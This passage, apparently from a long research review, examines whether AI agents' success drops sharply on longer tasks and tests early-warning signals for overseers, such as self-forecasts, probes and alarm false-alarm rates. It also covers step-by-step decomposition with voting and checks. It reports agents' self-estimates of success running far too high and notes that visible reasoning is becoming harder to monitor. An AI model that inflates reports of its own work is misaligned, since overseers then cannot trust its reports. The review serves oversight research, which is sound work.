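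These results cannot rule out a sharp drop in performance on software tasks, because the study groups tasks into only four ranges of length. Partial credit also smooths the decline, since an agent that finishes most of a job before failing still scores well.

Khanal and colleagues looked for abrupt changes within runs. They define a "meltdown" as a shift from coherent work to incoherent behaviour, such as repeating the same calls or inventing results, and found it in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. But they detect meltdowns by a sudden rise in the variety of tools used over five steps. This measure would miss an agent stuck repeating one call, because the variety falls, and it might flag an agent that moves normally from reading files to editing and testing them. The 19% figure is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often agents become incoherent.

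In real work, agents seem to fail often on short tasks and only somewhat more often on long ones, judging by figures from inside AI companies. The main source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By comparison, an agent with a 27-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 should complete over 80% of three-hour tasks.

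*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. It compares the companies' 80% horizons with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores, and the ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If OpenAI's 12-minute horizon and its 46% success rate at two to four hours describe the same agents, success declines very gradually as tasks get longer. A constant hazard that gave 80% success at 12 minutes would give between 1% and 11% at two to four hours. A Weibull curve through both figures has a k of about 0.46, closer to the human value than to the 0.6 typical of agents on METR's tasks.

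At OpenAI, agents' success depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

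### A reported collapse within sixteen steps

Of the studies of agents, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) most directly claims a collapse. It tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on four kinds of artificial task. In the kind most like agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each node to find the next. The table shows success rates for four of the models by number of steps.

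| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Some of these drops are sharp. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 80 points when the number of steps doubled from four to eight, whereas steadily compounding errors could lower it by at most 25 points. The rates all look like multiples of 1/15, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts, but that is enough to establish a fall of this size. Not every model followed the pattern. The smallest failed even at two steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better at four steps than at two.

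Mittal nevertheless concludes that success generally follows the compounding formula, r^H, where r is the reliability of each step and H is the number of steps. This formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed almost perfect up to a critical number of steps and then fell. The paper then uses the average reliability, 0.61, to project success at the typical lengths of well-known benchmarks and real deployments, but these projections do not follow from the formula.

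| Steps | Projection in the paper | 0.61^H |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% |
| 30 | 30% | under 0.0001% |
| 100 | 24% | effectively zero |

No other single value of r fits both projections either. A success rate of 42% after 8 steps requires a reliability of about 90% per step, and 24% after 100 steps requires 98.6%. The projections would make more sense as an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. If about a quarter of the model-task combinations were almost perfect and the rest fell to zero, the average would be near 24% at 100 steps. The paper does not give this explanation, and its projections are not a sound basis for estimating how reliable real agents are.

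Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But these averages include steps taken after an agent had gone wrong. Since agents in the study rarely recovered from a first error, accuracy would fall over a run even if the risk of a first error stayed constant.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

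All the curves based on task length use the time a person needs as a measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Human time is a reasonable guide on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described in the first section, but it can be a weak one elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and agents' success on video understanding tasks, and they interpret the results of Mertens and colleagues the same way. A flat curve may therefore mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for that kind of work. Agents could still fail abruptly as something else increases, such as the number of facts to track.

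The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of handling these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because when some people fail a task, the times of those who finish it understate its difficulty.

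*BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's method requires timing human workers in a separate study for each benchmark, and that estimating those times instead becomes unreliable when tasks are varied and open-ended. *BRIDGE* tries to predict human times from how well models do.

Very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to divide because each action depends on the last, while a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. If agents could reliably do 80 hours of work and keep good records, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

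Success could also fall steeply just beyond the lengths that METR has tested, if difficulty starts to rise faster there. METR's earlier tasks took people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate on longer ones. The logistic curve fitted to the shorter tasks would not predict such a drop.

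## Can the drop be seen coming?

Success may fall steeply just beyond the task lengths already tested, so an overseer has to estimate the limit before assigning a task or watch for signs of failure during the run. A useful warning sign appears early enough to act on and rarely appears in runs that would have succeeded. Researchers have tested several signals, but no one has yet shown that any of them reliably meets both conditions in frontier agents.

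### Extrapolating from shorter tasks

Extrapolation takes little work because it uses results the overseer already has, but it works only if success keeps falling along the same curve. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures on Song and Cai's smaller puzzles, so no curve fitted to those results could have located its drop near size 14.

Model rankings on short tasks are also a poor guide to rankings on long ones. Khanal and colleagues found that some models moved several places in the rankings between tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and tasks of two hours or more. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, and varied the time allowed. With an eighth of the full time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points. With the full time, Fable 5.2 led by 10 points. This result compares short and long runs of the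 same tasks, not short and long tasks, but it is another reason not to assume that an agent's performance on short work will hold on long work.

An overseer also needs to know roughly how long the new task is. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three recent models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These errors are cautious, since they make a task look longer than it is.

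### Repeating the same task

Running a task several times can reveal unreliability even if nobody knows the right answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs by four models and found that models were more often correct on questions where they took the same steps each time. Difficulty explains part of this, because models are both more consistent and more often correct on easy questions. But even among easy questions, Gemini 3 Pro was 16.5 percentage points more accurate when it behaved consistently, and GPT-5 was 6.8 points more accurate. Consistency made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got over 90% of the easy questions right either way.

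An agent can also give the same wrong answer in most of its runs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), an agent attempted 94 questions ten times each. It was right at least eight times on 62 of them. On another 21, it gave one answer in at least six runs but was right at most twice. Excluding the other 11 questions, which had mixed results, the agent was consistently wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

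When repeated runs of a harder task all have the same result, they have usually all failed. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. All three runs had the same result in 77% of model-task pairs, and in 84% of these, all three failed.

Repeating a task reveals even less when the drop is sharp. Every run succeeds well below the limit and fails well above it, so results are mixed only in a narrow range between, which in Song and Cai's puzzles was mainly sizes 13 and 14. An overseer who saw mixed results would know that the limit is close. If the results all matched, the overseer could not tell which side of the limit the task was on, unless someone could check the work or the failed runs went wrong in visibly different ways.

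### Asking the agent to predict its own success

Agents can forecast their own success, but their forecasts are usually much too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. A separate copy of each model, which could read files but not run tests, estimated the chance of success at several points.

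| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The confidence estimates fell about as much during runs that succeeded as during runs that failed, so the decline did not help predict which runs would fail.

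Forecasts made before the work began were only slightly better than guessing at separating successes from failures. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time for Opus 4.5, 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro, where guessing would give 50%. Consulting all three models didn't help. In 87% of cases, they made the same forecast about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

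When told to look for bugs, the reviewing copy gave a success estimate of 70% or higher to 45% of failed repairs, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction to the original estimates worked better.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to forecast their chance of success again after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so their forecasts were most informative early on and later became less informative than at the start. In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure.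 The models were capable of half the jobs, but every model put its average chance of success above 50%, even when shown the results of earlier jobs. Their decisions made sense given those estimates, so the losses came from the forecasts.

Models' forecasts of their own success may also fall more slowly than their actual success, which makes a limit harder for an overseer to find. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting tasks in a command-line terminal. On the easier of two test sets, they overestimated by between 13 points (GLM-5.2) and 38 points (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On the harder set, the range was 15 to 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. If the same happened at a sharp drop in success, the forecasts would be furthest off just beyond the limit.

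The best models of late 2026 are still overconfident. Cole and colleagues had 14 models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, forecast their scores on hidden tests from the logs of their finished runs. The forecasts were 21 points too high on average. Each model also gave a range that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the score fell within that range in only 55% of runs. Agents scored 18 points higher on the example cases they used to develop their work than on the hidden ones, but had forecast a gap of only 5.5 points. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned the risk that its work might not work as well on new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

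The forecasts were more useful for comparing attempts. Choosing the one with the highest forecast from eight attempts captured 41% of the gain from a perfect choice. An overseer could therefore use forecasts to choose among several attempts, but not to decide whether the chosen one is good enough.

Training can make a model's confidence a better predictor of failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched the final result of the task. In a simulated online shop, the chance that a step from a successful run had higher confidence than a step from a failed run rose from 46% to 85%. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 80%. After further training on live household tasks in a text-based simulator, the model's confidence at the first step predicted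 which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to separate good from bad attempts at the same task. Such confidence could help someone decide which tasks to delegate, if it still works on tasks longer than those used in training.

### Comparing the agent's record with the true state

During a run, an overseer could check whether the agent's picture of the world is still accurate. In Song and Cai's simulations, this check would have given a median of two steps' warning. However, Song and Cai analysed only failed runs, so the check's false-alarm rate is unknown.

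The comparison also needs a complete and correct list of the facts, which the simulator kept automatically but real tasks rarely provide. The facts that matter to a company's software project are spread across files, databases and people's inboxes, and some change without the agent doing anything. An overseer who had the full list could give it to the agent. Without it, an overseer can still check individual facts, such as whether a file exists or a test passes, but this helps only if the facts checked include the one the agent has wrong.

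Reasoning effort is easier to measure because it only requires counting tokens. But effort fell near the limit in the Apple study and rose on Zhao's longer tasks, where performance was less reliable, so neither a fall nor a rise is a dependable warning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), visible reasoning is also becoming less informative about what frontier models are doing.

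### Detecting a failure is easier than predicting one

Some signals become reliable only after the failure has begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on responses that degenerated into repetitive loops. With one Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started. With a Llama model, they gave warning of most loops in familiar kinds of text but of only 20% in text from new sources.

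Agents' own assessments have the same problem. *BAGEN* (2026) found that in failed attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, models that had used 60% of their budget still called the puzzle solvable more than 70% of the time. Their assessments changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of uncertainty taken partway through long research tasks were of limited use. It recommends letting the agent finish and retrying if its final confidence is low. This works better for research, where the user can discard a poor report, than for tasks that send emails or change a database.

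An alarm trained on past runs can give earlier notice. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes one that learns from runs labelled only with their final result. It did better than every alternative in all 24 comparisons, and the alternatives' alarms came just before the run ended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose language model, did no better than a simple statistical method when used to judge each step. Versions of the alarm that looked further ahead gave more notice but did not always catch more failures.

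### Leaving the usual path

Departing from what successful runs usually do may also be a sign that an agent is in trouble. For each Toolathlon task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the model under study. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. If the list has five tools and a run uses four of them plus two others, its adherence is 4/7, or 0.57.

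Lee then compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Successful runs had slightly higher adherence, by 0.06 on average. An unusual tool call also made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

But Lee found no clear gap after a tenth, a quarter or half of the run. At three quarters, the gap was 0.015 (p = 0.043). Lee tested five points, so one result just under the usual 0.05 threshold is weak evidence. An overseer would also have to guess when a run is three quarters finished.

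Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this without running the experiment, and the calculation assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. If a restarted run is instead like any other attempt, the gain would probably be four or five points, about half of Lee's estimate, because runs in this sample succeeded about 49% of the time overall.

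The sample also includes only tasks on which a model had mixed results, and an overseer would not know in advance which tasks those are. In 65% of model-task pairs, all three runs failed, and another attempt would rarely help. The method also needs several successful runs of the same task, which may not exist for tasks just longer than any that agents have completed.

### Plans that fail without an error message

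Some failures produce no signal when they happen. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied these latent failures in a simulated kitchen. A planner might cut raw chicken on a board, then slice salad vegetables on the same board without washing it. Every action is legal, so nothing stops the plan, and no later action can make the salad safe. Across 100 recipes and six models, between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained a latent failure. The best model produced a plan with no failures of any kind only 17% of the time.

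Step-by-step feedback made latent failures more common. When GPT-5.4 wrote the whole plan at once, it averaged 1.75 immediate failures, such as trying to pick something up with full hands, and 1.11 latent ones. When it saw the result of each action before choosing the next, it averaged 0.06 immediate failures and 1.98 latent ones. Lu and colleagues explain that feedback reveals illegal actions but not latent failures, and that repairs require extra actions, which create more chances for latent failures. A run without error messages is therefore weak evidence that the plan is working.

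Tracking the state was not enough either, because GPT-5.4 also had to consider whether the state was dangerous. Prompting it to track the state before each action cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. Prompting it to check for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55, and combining the two prompts cut them to 0.34.

These prompts prevent some failures, but an overseer can't use them to identify which plans still contain one. Lu and colleagues found those plans with a simulator that tracked the full state and had rules about which conditions were unsafe. Someone supervising an agent in a real kitchen or company would, at best, know part of the state and have an incomplete set of rules.

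### How many interruptions would an overseer face?

If failures are rare, even a good alarm will mostly interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of the runs that would fail (its hit rate) and 10% of the runs that would succeed (its false-alarm rate). The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

| Agent's failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Total interruptions | Share of alarms that are correct |
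|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 107 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 89% |

When an agent fails 5% of the time, the overseer has to interrupt 135 runs to catch 40 failures, and still misses ten others. An overseer who learns that most alarms are false may start to ignore them, which would be a mistake if the agent then gets longer tasks and its failure rate jumps to 50%.

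The number of alarms could reveal such a jump. In a batch of 20 tasks, the overseer would expect two or three alarms at a 5% failure rate and nine at a 50% rate. Nine alarms would be a good reason to suspect that the tasks had passed the agent's limit, even before anyone knew which alarms were correct. This works for batches of similar tasks, but not for a single long project.

The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected would make a much weaker alarm. Across all their methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed repairs were 70% or higher, and 11% of the forecasts for successful repairs were below 30%. An alarm that went off for forecasts below 30% would have caught at most 38% of the failed repairs and gone off for 11% of the successful ones. At those rates, if an agent failed 5% of the time, the alarm would catch at most 19 of the 50 failures in 1,000 tasks and raise about 105 false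 alarms.

Repeated checks add further false alarms. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. An alarm that rarely interrupts short tasks may therefore interrupt most long ones, even if the agent is doing nothing wrong.

### A test for frontier agents

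To test whether a signal works for frontier agents, researchers could run an agent on many different tasks, at closely spaced lengths ranging from almost certain success to almost certain failure. They would set the alarm's threshold using only the shorter tasks and apply it unchanged to the longer ones, as an overseer would have to. They would then measure the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the time between the alarm and the first error the agent could not undo. About 200 successful runs would be enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within three percentage points.

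The alarm should also do better than a forecast based only on task length and the number of steps taken so far. This comparison matters because, in Hathidara's results, a formula that did not use the model's confidence came close to the trained model in one environment and beat it in the other two.

The test should also show whether acting on the alarm helps. Lee proposes copying the agent's environment partway through a run, letting the agent continue in one copy and steering it back to the usual path in the other. Researchers could add a third copy in which the agent restarts from the beginning, and repeat the procedure at random moments when no alarm has gone off. If restarting helps just as much at those moments, the benefit comes from having another attempt, and the overseer does not need the alarm.

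## Does breaking a plan into checked steps remove the drop?

An overseer who can't predict the task length at which an agent will fail could instead split the work into pieces far shorter than that. Optimists think this removes the drop, because a model that is reliable over one step could complete a million of them if something checks each step before the next begins. Sceptics reply that this only moves the difficulty to finding the steps, building the checks and dealing with the steps that the model usually gets wrong.

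### A million moves without an error

The optimists' strongest result comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

For each move, MAKER starts a fresh prompt containing the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with one move and the position it leads to. MAKER sends the prompt several times, counts each reply as a vote, and accepts a reply once it has three more votes than any other. The next prompt includes the accepted move and position but no earlier history.

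MAKER discards some replies before counting the rest. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%, so MAKER throws out any that exceed 750. It also rejects badly formatted replies, including any that give a position in which a disk is missing or appears twice.

The researchers decided in advance what counted as a step, and their prompt gave the model a rule for choosing each move, so the model never had to plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not move the smallest disk. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure error rates on a sample of moves and choose the model and the number of votes before the full run.

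### How voting lowers the error rate

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, so any particular sequence of this kind has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

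p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If a model gets 99% of moves right, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a single vote, and 99^k to 1 if voting continues until one answer leads by k votes.

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
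| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Errors still compound, but a few more votes per move make them rare enough for the task. Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the first four usually agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

Voting is practical only if the steps are small. When each vote covers a block of moves, the vote is right only if every move in the block is right, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with block size. At 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 500 moves would take more than 100 times as much compute as voting on single moves.

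Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of getting the move right to 23%. MAKER came closest to this problem on one move that took 18 votes to settle, because several replies misread which disk was on top of a peg.

### Moves that voting cannot fix

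*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways for a model to carry out a known strategy in the Tower of Hanoi and in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with some moves that models usually get wrong. The model could write the whole solution in one reply, choose how many moves to make before restarting from the latest position, or make each move in a separate prompt. Separate prompts generally worked best, except that GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves between restarts.

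In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time, so voting could correct its mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, the models were almost always right on most moves, but on the larger puzzles they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck" because a model that is given only the current position can't detect an earlier mistake.

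The paper's own method, also called LEAD, starts by taking several separate votes on the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, LEAD has the model write out eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then counts the remaining sequences' predictions for the disputed move until one answer leads by three. The table shows how often each method solved Checkers Jumping.

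| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Separate prompts | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

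Voting on separate moves can make the drop sharper. With voting, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 16% when the puzzle grew by 25 moves, whereas a constant error rate would have lowered it only to about 72%. Voting makes a move that is usually right even more likely to be right, and a move that is usually wrong even more likely to be wrong, so one difficult move can decide the whole result. GPT-5.2's results with voting alternate between near-perfect success and complete failure as the puzzle grows, so success at one size doesn't reliably predict success at the next.

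LEAD helps because some moves are difficult only from a particular starting point. In the puzzle with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD still can't undo an accepted move, and unanimous votes can be wrong. With 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes from 17 to 70. Each solution then took about 43.5 million tokens (135,000 per move), compared with 2.1 million for ordinary voting.

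A check that needs much less computation might have caught many of these errors. On its hardest moves, o4-mini typically left out a checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote the new position, and GPT-5.2 typically added one. A short program could count the checkers and reject those replies, much as MAKER rejects positions with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without MAKER's step of discarding suspicious replies, so their results probably understate how well separate steps can work with a good check.

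### Feedback after every move

Showing a model the result of each move does not by itself remove the drop. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, so the models did not have to track the disks themselves. If poor tracking had caused the drop, this should have delayed or removed it, but it did neither.

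Instead, the models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating what they had done there, even though the prompt contained their full move history. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, with at most eight disks, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

These models had an automatic check and a chance to recover, since every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone. But the check covered only whether a move was legal, and an agent can make legal moves forever without getting closer to the goal. MAKER avoided this problem because its prompt included a procedure that always leads to the solution.

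### Leaving the search to a planner

A classical planner can take over the search altogether. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate problems into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and then ran the planner Fast Downward on the result. They tested seven kinds of problem, with 20 tasks each. In Blocks World, GPT-4 alone found a correct plan for 30% of the tasks, compared with 90% when it used the planner. On tasks where a robot barman mixes cocktails, success rose from 0% to 100%. Neither approach solved any of the floor-tile painting tasks.

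An expert had to write the rules of each world beforehand, and the prompt included an example of a translated problem. Without that example, GPT-4 and the planner solved none of the 140 tasks.

Newer systems need less help. The agent in *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) writes the rules itself, runs a planner and revises its work when something fails. It produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, some of which needed hundreds of steps, while the best result for models that planned directly was 74.5%. Earlier translation methods, which Laule and colleagues adapted for the comparison, reached at most 45.3%, so using a planner can be worse than planning directly if the translation is poor.

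A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the translated problem. In one test world, rings are stacked on pegs, and the models often wrote rules that let a robot take a ring from underneath another. A plan that follows such rules can be valid in the translation but impossible to carry out. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the main difficulty was writing a translation that worked when the planner ran it, which is harder than getting the syntax right.

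Having a model translate problems for a separate planner can also fail as problems grow, because the search can become too hard for the planner. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found that Gemini 3 Flash planned correctly at most 20% of the time with 30 blocks but translated problems with up to 100 blocks perfectly. The planner they used ran out of time on large problems, so they counted an exact translation as a success even when the planner found no plan.

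A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder, translated only 30% of the 100-block problems correctly when it did each one in a single pass, but 100% when it translated one sentence at a time. This works when each sentence becomes one line of PDDL. A sentence such as "the first 10,000 carts are in zone A" becomes thousands of lines, and on problems described this way, even the best models' accuracy sometimes fell by more than half. When the models instead wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL, the best ones made no mistakes.

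### Letting the model propose and a program check

A model can also propose plans for a separate program to check. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe a loop in which checkers, called critics, test each plan. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives an explanation and tries again. The critics can test different things, such as whether a journey stays within budget and its times are possible, so nobody has to express the whole problem in a planner's language.

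With up to 15 rounds of feedback, this approach solved 82% of Blocks World problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of Blocks World problems when the names in them were disguised, because the model rarely proposed a plan that was close to correct. A reliable critic prevents the system from returning a wrong plan, but the system still fails if the model never proposes a correct one.

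Someone also has to build the critics, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that experts do this once for each kind of problem, with a language model drafting the rules or the code. They argue that language models can't plan by themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition results contradict that claim, but long plans still need checking whether a model or another planner wrote them.

### Training models to work in small steps

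A model can also learn to work in small steps. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) uses a structured context window, an external memory divided into blocks. At each step, the model reads one block, carries out the instruction in it, writes new instructions to other blocks and chooses which block to read next. The text it reads at each step therefore stays about the same length however long the plan becomes.

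The researchers trained small models from scratch on the individual steps of a known algorithm. The models solved every test problem in basic Blocks World with up to 40 blocks. In the Tower of Hanoi, models trained without 5% of the possible steps solved an average of 92% of the puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most errors came from the arithmetic used to choose the next block. When the researchers replaced the numbered blocks with a stack, so that the model read only the top instruction, it solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks.

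Working in small steps did not help a model that had not learned the algorithm. Futuhi and Sturtevant ran Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model almost 800 times larger than theirs, in the same kind of loop to search mazes, and it failed every test. They trained their own models on puzzles of the same sizes as the test puzzles, so the results don't show whether the method extends to longer ones.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) did test longer problems in *To Infinity and Beyond*. They trained several kinds of model to use an external memory. One was Mamba, which has a fixed amount of internal memory. After training on additions of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was trained on eight disks and tested on 12, which requires a plan about 16 times as long. In the best of ten training runs, it succeeded 49% of the time.

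The same study included a more practical task, fixing a bug that affected several files. Some models learned to run the code, change up to three files, and repeat until the code worked. Others learned to read everything and make all the changes at once. On codebases larger than those used in training, Mamba failed with the second method but remained much more accurate with the first. The bug was always the same artificial kind, so the test is better evidence that frequent checks help than of how well the method would work on real software.

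### How often do real tasks allow this?

These methods work best when someone knows how to divide the task, checks are accurate and easy to run, and the agent can retry a step that fails. There is no good estimate of how many real tasks meet all these conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* leaves open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

Models can divide some tasks into steps themselves. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller ones and voted on the split and on each part. It multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. Large projects may not divide as neatly as multiplication. Cotra estimates that dividing a six-month software project cleanly could take two months.

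Checks have to be very accurate for long tasks. Suppose an agent gets 20% of the steps in a task wrong, a check catches 90% of the faulty steps, and the agent retries each step until it passes. About 2.4% of the accepted steps are still wrong. A ten-step task then succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 11% without checks, but a 100-step task succeeds only 8% of the time. If the check catches 99% of the faulty steps, the 100-step task succeeds 78% of the time. An imperfect check therefore lets an agent do longer tasks but does not remove the limit on their length.

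Outside programming, such checks are often hard to write. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had models translate goals written by video game testers, and some translations failed because the wording was ambiguous. No program can confirm that a plan meets a goal that isn't stated clearly. According to *TESS* (2026), most systems that combine language models with classical planners are also still limited to small problems and struggle when there are many objects. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that for NASA missions, human and automated critics can at best find no problems with a plan.

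The value of being able to recover can be calculated. If a planner goes wrong with probability ε at each step and recovers from an error with probability at most c, Futuhi and Sturtevant show that after many steps its chance of being wrong is at least

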